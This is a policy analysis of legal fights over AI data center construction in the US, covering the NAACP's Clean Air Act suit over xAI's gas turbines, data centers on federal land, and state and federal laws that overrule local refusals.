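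The NAACP says the turbines have little in common with that equipment. Each weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The NAACP also argues that a state agency has no power to exempt a plant that the Clean Air Act covers, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. In January 2026 the EPA said such turbines need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

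The argument that the turbines are "temporary" has also weakened over time. According to the lawsuit, the first turbines date from August 1, 2025, and xAI announced the removal plan on July 31, 2026, one day short of a year. With only 11 turbines off by the end of August and a year of removals ahead, some will probably stay longer than the 12 months assumed under the exemption.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

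The Clean Air Act lets private individuals and groups sue a polluter that breaks certain emission or permit rules. They can ask a court to order compliance and impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury. For some claims, they must give the polluter, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice before suing. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

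The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, about 0.2% of the data center's $20 billion cost (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, 2026). If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. A judge can set a much lower penalty, and may well do so because the state regulator told the company it needed no permit.

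An order to stop running the turbines would be much worse for xAI than a fine, because its chips would sit idle. On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continues. Judge Debra Brown scheduled a hearing for August 24 but does not appear to have ruled on the request. Meanwhile, xAI more than doubled the number of turbines.

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

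On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Its argument about the statute runs as follows:

1. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join a private suit at any time.
2. A party that joins in this way has the same rights as an original plaintiff.
3. A plaintiff can drop a case without the court's permission before the defendant files an answer, and xAI had not filed one.
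4. The government is the Act's main enforcer and private groups only fill gaps, so its decision to drop the case should bind the NAACP.

The department also argued that the president's power to execute federal law under Article II of the Constitution includes deciding when not to enforce it. On this view, a private group that seeks penalties for the Treasury over the president's objection would be using a power that belongs to the executive.

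It also argued that the case threatened national security. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, said in a declaration that xAI's Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical operations on both secret and top-secret networks. He credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. He also warned that a shortage of energy or spare computing capacity could severely affect many of the department's tools. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi wrote that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

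The department argued that the judge should not weigh any of this evidence because courts have no role in reviewing the government's reasons for dropping an enforcement case. On that theory, the government could have ended the suit for a much weaker reason than a military need for Grok. The declaration also does not establish whether the military's work depends on these particular turbines or could move to other computers.

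The Justice Department's legal theory was new. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* notes that no court has adopted the theory's central claim and that the federal government took a different position in the past. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* compares the power the department wants with the government's power to dismiss suits under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government. Congress did not write such a power into the Clean Air Act.

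The department also seems to have made a procedural mistake, since it first filed the motion without the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin. It corrected this in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026). Zeldin was then asking the court to end a suit over turbines that the EPA had said in January needed permits.

### What the judge decided in October

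Brown ruled on October 19 that the EPA administrator could join the case but could not end it. She reasoned that Congress had allowed private suits so that people could sue when regulators do not act, and had let the EPA or the state block them only by bringing its own court case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Neither had done so. The removal agreement that xAI reached with Mississippi's agency in July does not appear to be a court case, so it would not meet that test.

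The judge called the national security argument irrelevant to the motion and did not share the government's constitutional doubts. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act would let the government dismiss the suit by itself.

The government had already appealed in September to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. xAI filed a supporting brief saying that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. The appeals court refused to pause the case, and Brown held that the appeal was premature because she had not yet ruled.

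On October 23 the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It wants Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". This is largely the argument she rejected four days earlier, so the department probably expects to lose again and appeal. It may find some sympathy at the Fifth Circuit. The department's June brief quotes a 2024 dissent by Edith Jones, a judge on that court, who wrote that the law allows such suits only with the consent of the authorities.

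Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on October 30. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan, and that private suits of this kind are constitutional. She wrote that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so they are not exercising the government's power. She accepted that the state agency had told xAI its view, but said that view did not bind the court.

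This leaves xAI without its main excuse for having no permits, although Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law. No later ruling had appeared by late November. If xAI finishes removing the temporary turbines before the case ends, an order to stop running them would have little effect, and the dispute would be mostly about penalties.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* says a win for the NAACP would confirm that private groups can sometimes enforce the Clean Air Act even when a state agency has approved a project. A state then could not guarantee that a developer may skip a federal permit. If the Justice Department won, a developer with a friendly governor and president would have much less to fear. E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* says the department will probably extend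 its legal theory to antitrust and civil rights laws.

A win for the department would help a developer less in a hostile state. Mississippi agreed with the federal government about xAI, but a state that wanted a plant closed could refuse the permit or bring its own enforcement case.

### On-site power beyond xAI

Few developers have got as far with on-site power as xAI. A quarter of planned US data center capacity is due to have its own power supply, but very little of that capacity is running yet.

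Cost is one reason. John Ketchum, chief executive of the energy company NextEra, said in 2025 that a gas plant his company had built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. An off-grid site needs spare capacity, so a 500 MW campus would have to install 650 to 850 MW of generators. At Ketchum's price, the generators would cost about $1.6 billion to $2 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion for the campus at the Saline Township project's cost per megawatt. A company that is also buying many billions of dollars of chips may accept this expense to open a year or two earlier, but a developer without a tenant probably can't afford it.

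By 2025, buyers of the largest turbines also faced waits of several years, which could be as long as the wait for a grid connection. xAI avoided that wait by using trailer-mounted units and converted jet engines. Small turbines like these generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and without modern emissions controls they pollute more.

#### State exemptions from utility regulation

A company that generates power only for itself is usually not a utility under state law. But many data center developers would rather pay a specialist to build and run the plant. If that specialist sells electricity to the data center, the state may treat it as a utility. The specialist could then need approval from the state's utility commission, and its sales might infringe the local utility's monopoly.

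Several states have loosened these rules. New Hampshire's House Bill 672 (2025) exempts off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation. Utah's Senate Bill 132 (2025) lets customers that need 100 MW or more buy power from a private supplier under certain conditions, including through a system with no connection to the grid. West Virginia's House Bill 2014 created special districts where private power plants can serve data centers outside the normal utility rules.

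These states are deliberately giving up some leverage. A commission that does not regulate the supplier cannot impose minimum payments like Ohio's. It also has less need to, because a plant that is not connected to the grid does not leave households paying for unused power lines. Households may still pay more for gas if many such plants compete for it.

#### Proposals in Congress and at the EPA

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton proposed the DATA Act, which would exempt new off-grid power systems for large customers from federal electricity regulation. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring data centers to get their power from outside the grid, to protect other customers from higher bills. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, nearly every large data center that burned gas would need an air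 permit, which might give state air agencies more influence.

The EPA has been trying to shorten the delay before construction. In September 2025 it told officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that a chip manufacturer did not have to wait for an air permit to start building the parts of a factory that emit nothing. The agency said it would add this interpretation to its rules in 2026. Under such a rule, a data center developer could pour foundations and put up buildings while the state reviewed the permit application for its turbines.

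That would not have made xAI's conduct lawful, because xAI installed and ran the turbines themselves. The change could still weaken a state's position. Officials may hesitate to refuse a permit application they find inadequate once a developer has spent $1 billion on the buildings and hired hundreds of people, even if the law says the developer built at its own risk.

### How far on-site power frees a developer

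A data center that never connects to the grid avoids the utility's queue, the commission's tariff and, in Texas, the grid operator's power to cut off its electricity in an emergency. But many developers want to keep a grid connection as a backup, or to move onto the grid once the utility has built the lines. These developers have to accept the utility's terms, though they can negotiate while their computers are running. Where PJM runs the grid, developers who share a power plant's grid connection also remain subject to PJM's rules.

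Other powers become stronger. The air permit is much harder to get for a gas plant than for backup generators, and New York's pause covers discretionary air permits, so the pause would apply to a developer there who chose gas over the grid. Some states require separate approval of the power plant's site. Ohio's siting board, for example, reviews plants of 50 MW or more. The local government still has to allow the buildings, and neighbours may object more to turbines than to a power line. Residents near Southaven have filed a separate suit over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

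An air agency also keeps some control after the plant opens. It can inspect the turbines, fine the owner for excess emissions and demand changes when the operating permit comes up for renewal. Limits on the turbines' hours or emissions can limit how much computing the data center can do, and a utility commission rarely has such a direct way to restrict a running data center.

On-site power therefore helps a developer most where the state wants the project. Mississippi could have required permits in July 2025 and delayed Colossus 2 by months, but it chose not to. The October rulings do not seem to have discouraged Musk from building there. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced both centers in late October and that more permits are in progress.

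## Data centers on federal land and under faster federal permits

Mississippi let xAI run its turbines without permits, but few developers can count on that much help from a state. The federal government can also help, because it owns more than a quarter of the country's land and issues some of the permits that large projects need. It is now using its land and its permitting power to get data centers built, partly to "overcome growing local opposition", according to a news summary in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). The largest of these projects, at a former uranium plant in Ohio, had cleared ground but no foundations by November 2026. Its developer now plans to put most of the buildings on private land nearby.

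### The July 2025 order

President Trump signed the main order on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, gives the full text. It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

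- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 MW of demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that meets the definition also passes the second test, so the other three tests matter mainly for supporting projects such as power lines, pipelines, power plants and chip factories. The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, but not wind or solar.

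Much of the order concerns environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as granting a permit or a lease. An agency can skip the study if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a category of actions that normally have no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers and directed a White House council to coordinate new ones. It also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. NEPA does not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal permit or money, so these changes do not help such a project.

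The order also opens a fast-track programme called FAST-41 to data centers. Under the 2015 law that created it, a federal Permitting Council publishes a timetable for each agency's decisions and presses the agencies to keep to it. It also cuts the time opponents have to sue over a federal approval from six years to two. The law does not change what an applicant must prove, and it binds state agencies only if the state opts in.

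The order told the Army to consider a new nationwide permit for work in wetlands and streams. Nationwide permits approve a category of minor work in advance. When the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026, it listed data centers under the existing permit for commercial buildings. That permit covers projects that destroy up to half an acre of wetland or stream. A campus that would destroy more still needs an individual permit.

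Finally, the order told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers, and told the Defense Department to competitively lease land on military bases. All these instructions are subject to existing law, and the order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

### What the earlier order asked of developers

The July order revoked one that President Biden had signed six months earlier, which also offered federal sites. According to the American Public Power Association, Biden's order told the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for gigawatt-scale AI data centers. It attached more conditions than the July order. Tenants had to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive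 Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden promised that the sites would not raise families' costs and that small businesses and startups would get some of the capacity. The order also called for developers to evaluate the national-security implications of the AI models they built there.

As that last condition shows, the government as landlord can require a tenant to accept lease terms about what its computers do, which a zoning board or a utility generally cannot. Trump's order does not require such terms. The Energy Department could still put them in a lease, but a developer with offers from private landowners might then go elsewhere.

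### The sites and their developers

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it chose four to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The first site to hold a groundbreaking was the former Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio, which was not one of the four.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Planned power | Latest reported status |
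|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW, mostly on private land | Grid for the first 800 MW, then mainly new gas plants | Land cleared, no foundations (November 2026) |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer chosen, completion expected in 2031 (July 2026) |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, first gas and later nuclear | Lease under negotiation (July 2026) |
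| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | Proposals turned down (August 2026) |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment at Paducah at more than $100 billion. NextEra Energy will build and own the power plant. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge, has chosen Amentum only to negotiate a phased lease. NNSA (2026) says any deal still needs safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals.

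The Department of Energy offered two parcels at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres. Companies submitted proposals by the December 2025 deadline, but the department turned them down to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The two surrounding counties had adopted two-year moratoria on data centers. The moratoria do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, and the department did not cite them as a reason for rejecting the proposals. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes the Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River projects but mentions no developer for Idaho.

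The military leases its land under a separate law. In October 2025 the Air Force invited bids for about 3,100 acres on five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. Tenants must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, for example by improving the base's facilities. The law also lets state and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the property.

### Portsmouth's move onto private land

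The Portsmouth plant, near Piketon in Pike County, enriched uranium for decades and used a lot of electricity. Its closure left spare capacity on the high-voltage lines that served it, and those lines may be worth more to a developer than the land.

Federal officials broke ground at the Portsmouth site in March 2026 with SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank. In April the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) still described the project as on "leased land". Baxtel's *SB Energy*, a trade directory entry, says an SB Energy subsidiary leased only 189 acres from the department in February for the first data center building.

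SB Energy's FAST-41 application, *Portsmouth Data Center*, gives a different location, placing the whole 10 GW complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The company asks for help only with a wetlands permit from the Army Corps and says it needs no permitting support from the Energy Department. In June the project became the first to join the programme's computing category, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026).

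In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). According to SB Energy's share-sale filing, the campus will have 17 buildings with 8,024 MW of computing equipment, and most of the buildings will not be on Energy Department property (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). The buildings average 472 MW each, so if only the first stands on the 189 leased acres, about 6% of the campus's computing capacity will be on federal land, although officials announced it as a federal-land project.

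Contamination may be one reason for the move, since the old plant is still being cleaned up. On private land, the company also avoids negotiating each parcel with a federal landlord. But the state and the county keep all their usual powers over most of the campus.

Fast-tracking has not prevented delays, because a published timetable can stop an agency from stalling but does little when the applicant changes the project. In September the Permitting Council said the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. The company halved the area in its state permit application, from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, though it still plans 10 GW in total (Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). It began grading land where it would not disturb streams, and expected to start building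 the first 800 MW by the end of the year and open it in phases from 2028.

#### What the project still needs from Ohio

SB Energy needs Ohio's permission to fill streams and wetlands, and the gas plants and the main power line need approval from the state's siting board. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis, reports that the first gas plant (1.77 GW) had hearings scheduled for December 10 and January 6. A 5 GW plant had not yet reached the formal application stage.

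The gas plants also need financing. SB Energy's FAST-41 application says the Commerce Department awarded them funding under a trade agreement with Japan, but its share-sale filing says the company has no agreement with any government body on funding them. If the financing fails, Ohio's approval will make little difference beyond the first 800 MW, which will run mainly on the existing grid.

AEP Ohio is the local utility, so its data center tariff should cover that first phase and require minimum grid charges on 680 MW of the 800 MW. At the rate used to estimate revenue in the tariff case, those charges would total about $370 million over eight years.

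Pike County (2026) is bargaining too, and has published draft terms under which the company would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings. Most of that would come as $5.4 million per building per year. In exchange, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The company would owe $120 million of the total by September 2029, even if no building was running. Saline Township, which was facing a lawsuit, settled for $14 million on a 1.4 GW project. Pike County is asking for almost 20 times as much per megawatt of computing equipment, though it would give up tax revenue.

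### Which state laws apply on federal land

State law can still apply on federally owned land, depending largely on what kind of legal authority, or jurisdiction, the federal government holds over the parcel.

The federal government has exclusive jurisdiction over some land, known as federal enclaves, including parts of many older military bases. The Constitution allows this where a state consents to the federal purchase of land for forts and similar purposes, and states can also cede authority later. State laws passed after the transfer generally do not apply in an enclave unless the state reserved the right to apply them or Congress allows them, so a county's new ban on data centers would have no force there. However, Congress has extended federal pollution laws to enclaves and required federal facilities to obey many state pollution rules.

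On most federal land, the government is closer to an ordinary landowner, and state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. Since 1940, Congress has presumed that the government did not take jurisdiction over newly acquired land unless an official formally accepted it. The government set up all five Energy Department sites in the 1940s and 1950s, so they are probably not enclaves unless it formally accepted jurisdiction. Jurisdiction can differ between parcels on the same base, so a developer would want to check before signing a lease.

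#### The Granite Rock case

*California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987) is the leading case on private companies working on ordinary federal land. Granite Rock mined limestone in a national forest at Big Sur with the Forest Service's approval. California's coastal agency told it to get a state permit as well. The company argued that federal law barred the state from requiring one, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4.

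In her opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished land-use planning, which chooses how land is used, from environmental regulation, which limits the damage from whatever use is chosen. The Court assumed, without deciding, that federal law displaced state land-use planning in the forest. But it held that California could still require a permit to enforce environmental limits.

For a data center on leased federal land, this suggests that a county could not use zoning to reserve the site for farming, but that the state could limit pollution from the data center's turbines or harm to streams. The point about zoning is less certain, because the Court based its assumption on laws for managing national forests and public land, and the Energy Department leases its sites under other laws. A county might argue that its zoning still binds a private tenant who is building for a private customer.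 The county would probably lose if its zoning blocked a use that the department had lawfully approved, but a developer in a hurry would still want to avoid a lawsuit over the question.

A pause like New York's is harder to classify. It works through environmental permits, which suggests that it is a valid state rule. But it delays all large data centers, however little damage a particular one would do. O'Connor acknowledged that an environmental rule could be so severe that it made a use of land commercially impractical, which would blur the distinction. A developer on federal land could argue that an open-ended refusal to process permits has that effect. New York could reply that its pause is temporary and will end when the state finishes studying the environmental effects. That reply is reasonable for a year but becomes weaker if the study takes much longer.

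States may also have a say in the lease itself. One of the leasing laws that Trump's order cites covers surplus Energy Department property. If a site is not on the federal list of priority toxic cleanups, the department must ask a state official to agree that leasing it is safe. Paducah is on the list, but Portsmouth is not. If the official does not respond within 60 days, the department can go ahead. The department can also lease land under the Atomic Energy Act, which does not have a similar step, so a state could not rely on withholding its agreement to stop a project.

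### Who may sell power to a private tenant

Where the local utility has a monopoly, it normally covers a private tenant on federal land too, unless the land is an enclave.

The Paducah partners have arranged their project accordingly. NextEra will own the power plant but will not sell its output directly to Brookfield next door. Big Rivers Electric will provide wholesale power, and Jackson Purchase Energy, the local cooperative, will provide retail service. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the agreement, which gives Kentucky much the same power over an Energy Department project as Arizona had over Project Blue. Kentucky could delay the campus by rejecting the first version of the deal.

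A provision in the 1988 defense spending law forbids federal agencies to spend appropriated money on electricity in a way that conflicts with state utility law, including exclusive service areas. Congress passed it after the Air Force sought competing suppliers for a base in South Dakota. The provision does not directly bind a private tenant, because the tenant spends its own money. But it discourages a workaround in which an agency buys power from an outside supplier and passes it on to the data center.

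Even that limit is weaker on enclaves. In a later dispute over the same South Dakota base, a federal appeals court held that the 1988 provision did not extend state utility law to the enclave. A military base under exclusive jurisdiction may therefore be the best place for a developer to escape a state's electricity terms. A developer that draws on the local grid would still have to deal with a utility regulated by the state commission, and one that runs its own plant would still have to meet the federal air-pollution rules that applied to xAI.

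### Wetland permits and state certification

States have a further check that works the same way on federal and private land. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, anyone who needs a federal permit for work that may discharge into protected waters must first get the state to certify that the work will meet water-quality requirements. A wetlands permit from the Army Corps normally counts. The state has four options:

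1. It can certify the project, and the Corps can then issue its permit.
2. It can certify the project with conditions, which become part of the federal permit.
3. It can refuse, in which case the Corps may not issue the permit.
4. It can waive its right to decide, which also happens automatically if it does not act within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of one year.

A state can therefore veto a federal permit, which very few state powers allow. Its reasons must be connected to water quality, so a developer could go to court if the state refused because a campus would raise electricity bills or because residents dislike AI.

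Each recent administration has changed how broadly a state may review a project's effects on water quality. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld conditions on both a dam's discharge and the flow of the river. A 2020 federal rule limited states to considering discharges, and a 2023 rule let them consider the whole activity again. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed restoring the limit to discharges. Under that approach, Ohio could consider what happens when SB Energy fills a stream, but would have a harder time setting conditions on how the finished campus uses water.

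The proposal would matter less in states with their own water permits than in states that rely on the federal system and have few wetland rules of their own, because section 401 governs only what a state may demand as part of a federal permit.

Developers can also avoid the state's veto by building where they don't have to fill protected wetlands or streams. They then need no Corps permit, so the state has nothing to certify under section 401. SB Energy, for example, started grading on land where it did not have to disturb waterways. If the damage is small enough for a nationwide permit, the state has usually certified the whole category in advance and does not bargain over each project. The veto is therefore most useful against very large sites, where streams are hard to avoid.

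### How much capacity the sites could hold

The data centers at Paducah and Savannah River would together total 2.8 GW. Adding one Portsmouth building brings the total on Energy Department land to about 3.3 GW. If the whole Portsmouth campus counts as a federal project, the total is 12.8 GW. These totals exclude military bases.

The share this represents depends on what counts as planned capacity. Database figures cited by Lawson and colleagues imply that developers have announced roughly 360 GW nationally, much of which they will never build. One utility, PPL, projects about 50 GW of possible new demand in Kentucky and Pennsylvania, mostly from data centers (DiGangi 2026, *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant*). A more realistic yardstick is the growth that Smith, Hubbard and colleagues forecast between 2024 and 2030, which works out to an average draw of about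 52 GW.

| | On Energy Department land (3.3 GW) | Including all of Portsmouth (12.8 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of announced capacity (about 360 GW) | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Compared with forecast growth, 2024 to 2030 (about 52 GW) | 6% | 25% |

The second row overstates the relative size of the federal projects. It compares their maximum size with the industry's average draw, and Paducah and the last parts of Portsmouth are not due until 2031 and 2032. But AI companies want very large sites, and few private campuses come close to 10 GW.

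The department has enough land for more data centers. At the density of SB Energy's lease, which puts 472 MW on 189 acres, the 3,550-acre Paducah site could in principle hold almost 9 GW, although the department does not expect to finish cleaning it up until 2065. Electricity is a tighter limit than land, as it is on private sites. The campuses can use spare capacity on old transmission lines, but they also need new power plants, and the first one at Portsmouth was still waiting for its hearings before the state siting board in early December.

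## Laws and court doctrines that can overrule a refusal

Few data centers will be built on federal land, so most developers who are refused have to get the refusal overruled or build elsewhere. A state can overrule a refusal by its counties or cities, the federal government can sometimes overrule one by a state, and a court can overrule either. West Virginia has already taken zoning power over large data centers away from its localities, but Congress has not, even in a major permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

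### West Virginia's ban on local rules

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, the 2025 law that created special districts for private power plants, also covers large data centers. The state code's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* (2025) declares that the state intends "to occupy the whole field". Once the state's Department of Commerce certifies a data center, counties and municipalities cannot apply their zoning, noise, lighting or building-permit rules to it, even under home rule.

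West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) sets the threshold at 90 MW for the computers alone and covers sites that open in July 2025 or later. A site at that threshold would draw about 108 to 126 MW with cooling, based on Epoch AI's multiplier. Smaller data centers remain subject to local rules.

A certified data center must still follow the state building code and pay local service fees, utility charges and property tax at the ordinary rates. But most of the property tax now goes to the state, according to the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025). Counties therefore lost much of the revenue that might have persuaded them to accept a data center, as well as the power to refuse one.

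Residents have tried to recover some control, but in February 2026 West Virginia's House of Delegates voted down two amendments that residents had often asked for. It then approved the department's rules for certifying data centers, as Coyne (2026) reports in *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*.

A state can also overrule a locality that wants a data center. Maine's vetoed moratorium would have done this to the town of Jay.

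### San Marcos and the Texas laws against local bans

On June 16, 2026, San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers. Its council voted 4–3 to define data centers in the zoning code and allow them nowhere in the city (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*). San Marcos is one of 352 Texas cities with home rule, which lets them write their own zoning codes.

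Texas counties have much less power. Hill County repealed its moratorium after a developer sued it for $100 million. Hood County dropped a proposed moratorium after State Senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general whether counties could impose one.

Bettencourt told Ma that he would challenge the San Marcos ban too, under two state laws. House Bill 2559, passed in 2025, restricts indefinite moratoria on certain kinds of development. San Marcos can reply that it changed the list of permitted uses, which is ordinary zoning, and did not suspend applications. A judge may not accept that distinction, since a permanent ban is harsher than the moratoria the law restricts.

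The other law, a 2023 statute that critics call the "Death Star" law, restricts local rules that contradict state law. To use it, Bettencourt would need to find a state law that the ban contradicts. This looks like the weaker challenge, because Texas expressly gives cities the power to zone, and Senate Bill 6 regulates how large data centers connect to the grid, not where they can be built.

No court appears to have ruled on the ban. When the ban passed, developers had proposed no data centers inside the city but at least two in the unincorporated part of Hays County around it, where county commissioners could only pass a nonbinding resolution.

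### Why more states may not follow West Virginia

Advocates of new housing have had some success persuading state legislatures to overrule local zoning. Christian Britschgi, writing in Reason magazine, doubts that this will work for data centers. Neighbors oppose an apartment block while people elsewhere in the state want cheaper rents, so a legislator can gain votes by overruling the neighbors. But large majorities now oppose data centers in their own communities, and a growing number of governors have restricted them.

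The share of state data center bills that created or increased incentives also fell, from more than 32% in the previous set of bills to about 11% in the 2026 sessions, according to *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026). *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia and Texas, campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers. The new Texas governor could veto a bill to strip cities of their zoning power over data centers.

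Existing state laws remain in force even when they are unpopular, though. West Virginia passed its law before opposition had spread so widely, and its House has since declined to soften it. A general law like Texas's from 2023 can also block a local ban without any legislator having to vote for data centers. Localities had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers by August 2026, according to the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, so developers have many chances to test the older state laws.

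### What the White House and Congress proposed

Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities without data centers would "end up being backwards and poor". His administration's formal proposals have been much more cautious about local control.

In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump told White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. But the draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". That exception would allow a federal deadline for all kinds of construction permits, but not a federal ban on data center moratoria.

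The exemption applies only to the proposed legislation. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it did not exempt data center laws from those challenges. The task force could argue that a state's pause is an AI law that burdens interstate commerce. It does not appear to have made that argument against New York.

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave state zoning laws alone, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. It also sought easier permits for on-site power, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026). Congress does not appear to have enacted the framework.

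Some members of Congress want to strengthen local refusals. Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill in June to protect localities from lawsuits by developers whose data centers they reject. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) quotes him saying he wants to shield small towns from "the legal wrath of billion-dollar corporations". The bill is meant for places like Saline Township, which settled because it feared a judgment it couldn't pay.

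| Proposal | Effect on state and local refusals | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI framework (March) | Would leave zoning alone | Apparently not enacted |
| Local Control Protection Act (June) | Would protect localities from developers' lawsuits | Apparently not passed |
| House bill on electricity costs (September) | Would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the electricity costs they cause | Passed by the House, apparently not by the Senate |
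| National moratorium | Would stop construction even where localities want it | Little support in Congress |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Weakens some state powers over water and transmission lines | Signed on December 3 |

The House passed the electricity bill overwhelmingly (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). A Senate Democrat then blocked what appears to be the same proposal (Weaver, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*, 2026). A national moratorium was not on the House energy committee's July agenda (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

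#### The December permitting law

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1. The act sets tighter deadlines for federal environmental reviews and makes approvals harder to challenge in court. Liu and colleagues report that it also reduces states' ability to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines.

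Those are two of the stronger powers a state has over a very large campus. The new law may therefore help a developer who has local approval but is still waiting for water permits or transmission. It does much less for a developer whose rezoning request a county has refused. Justin Teresi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects permitting and zoning powers to remain the basis of temporary moratoria.

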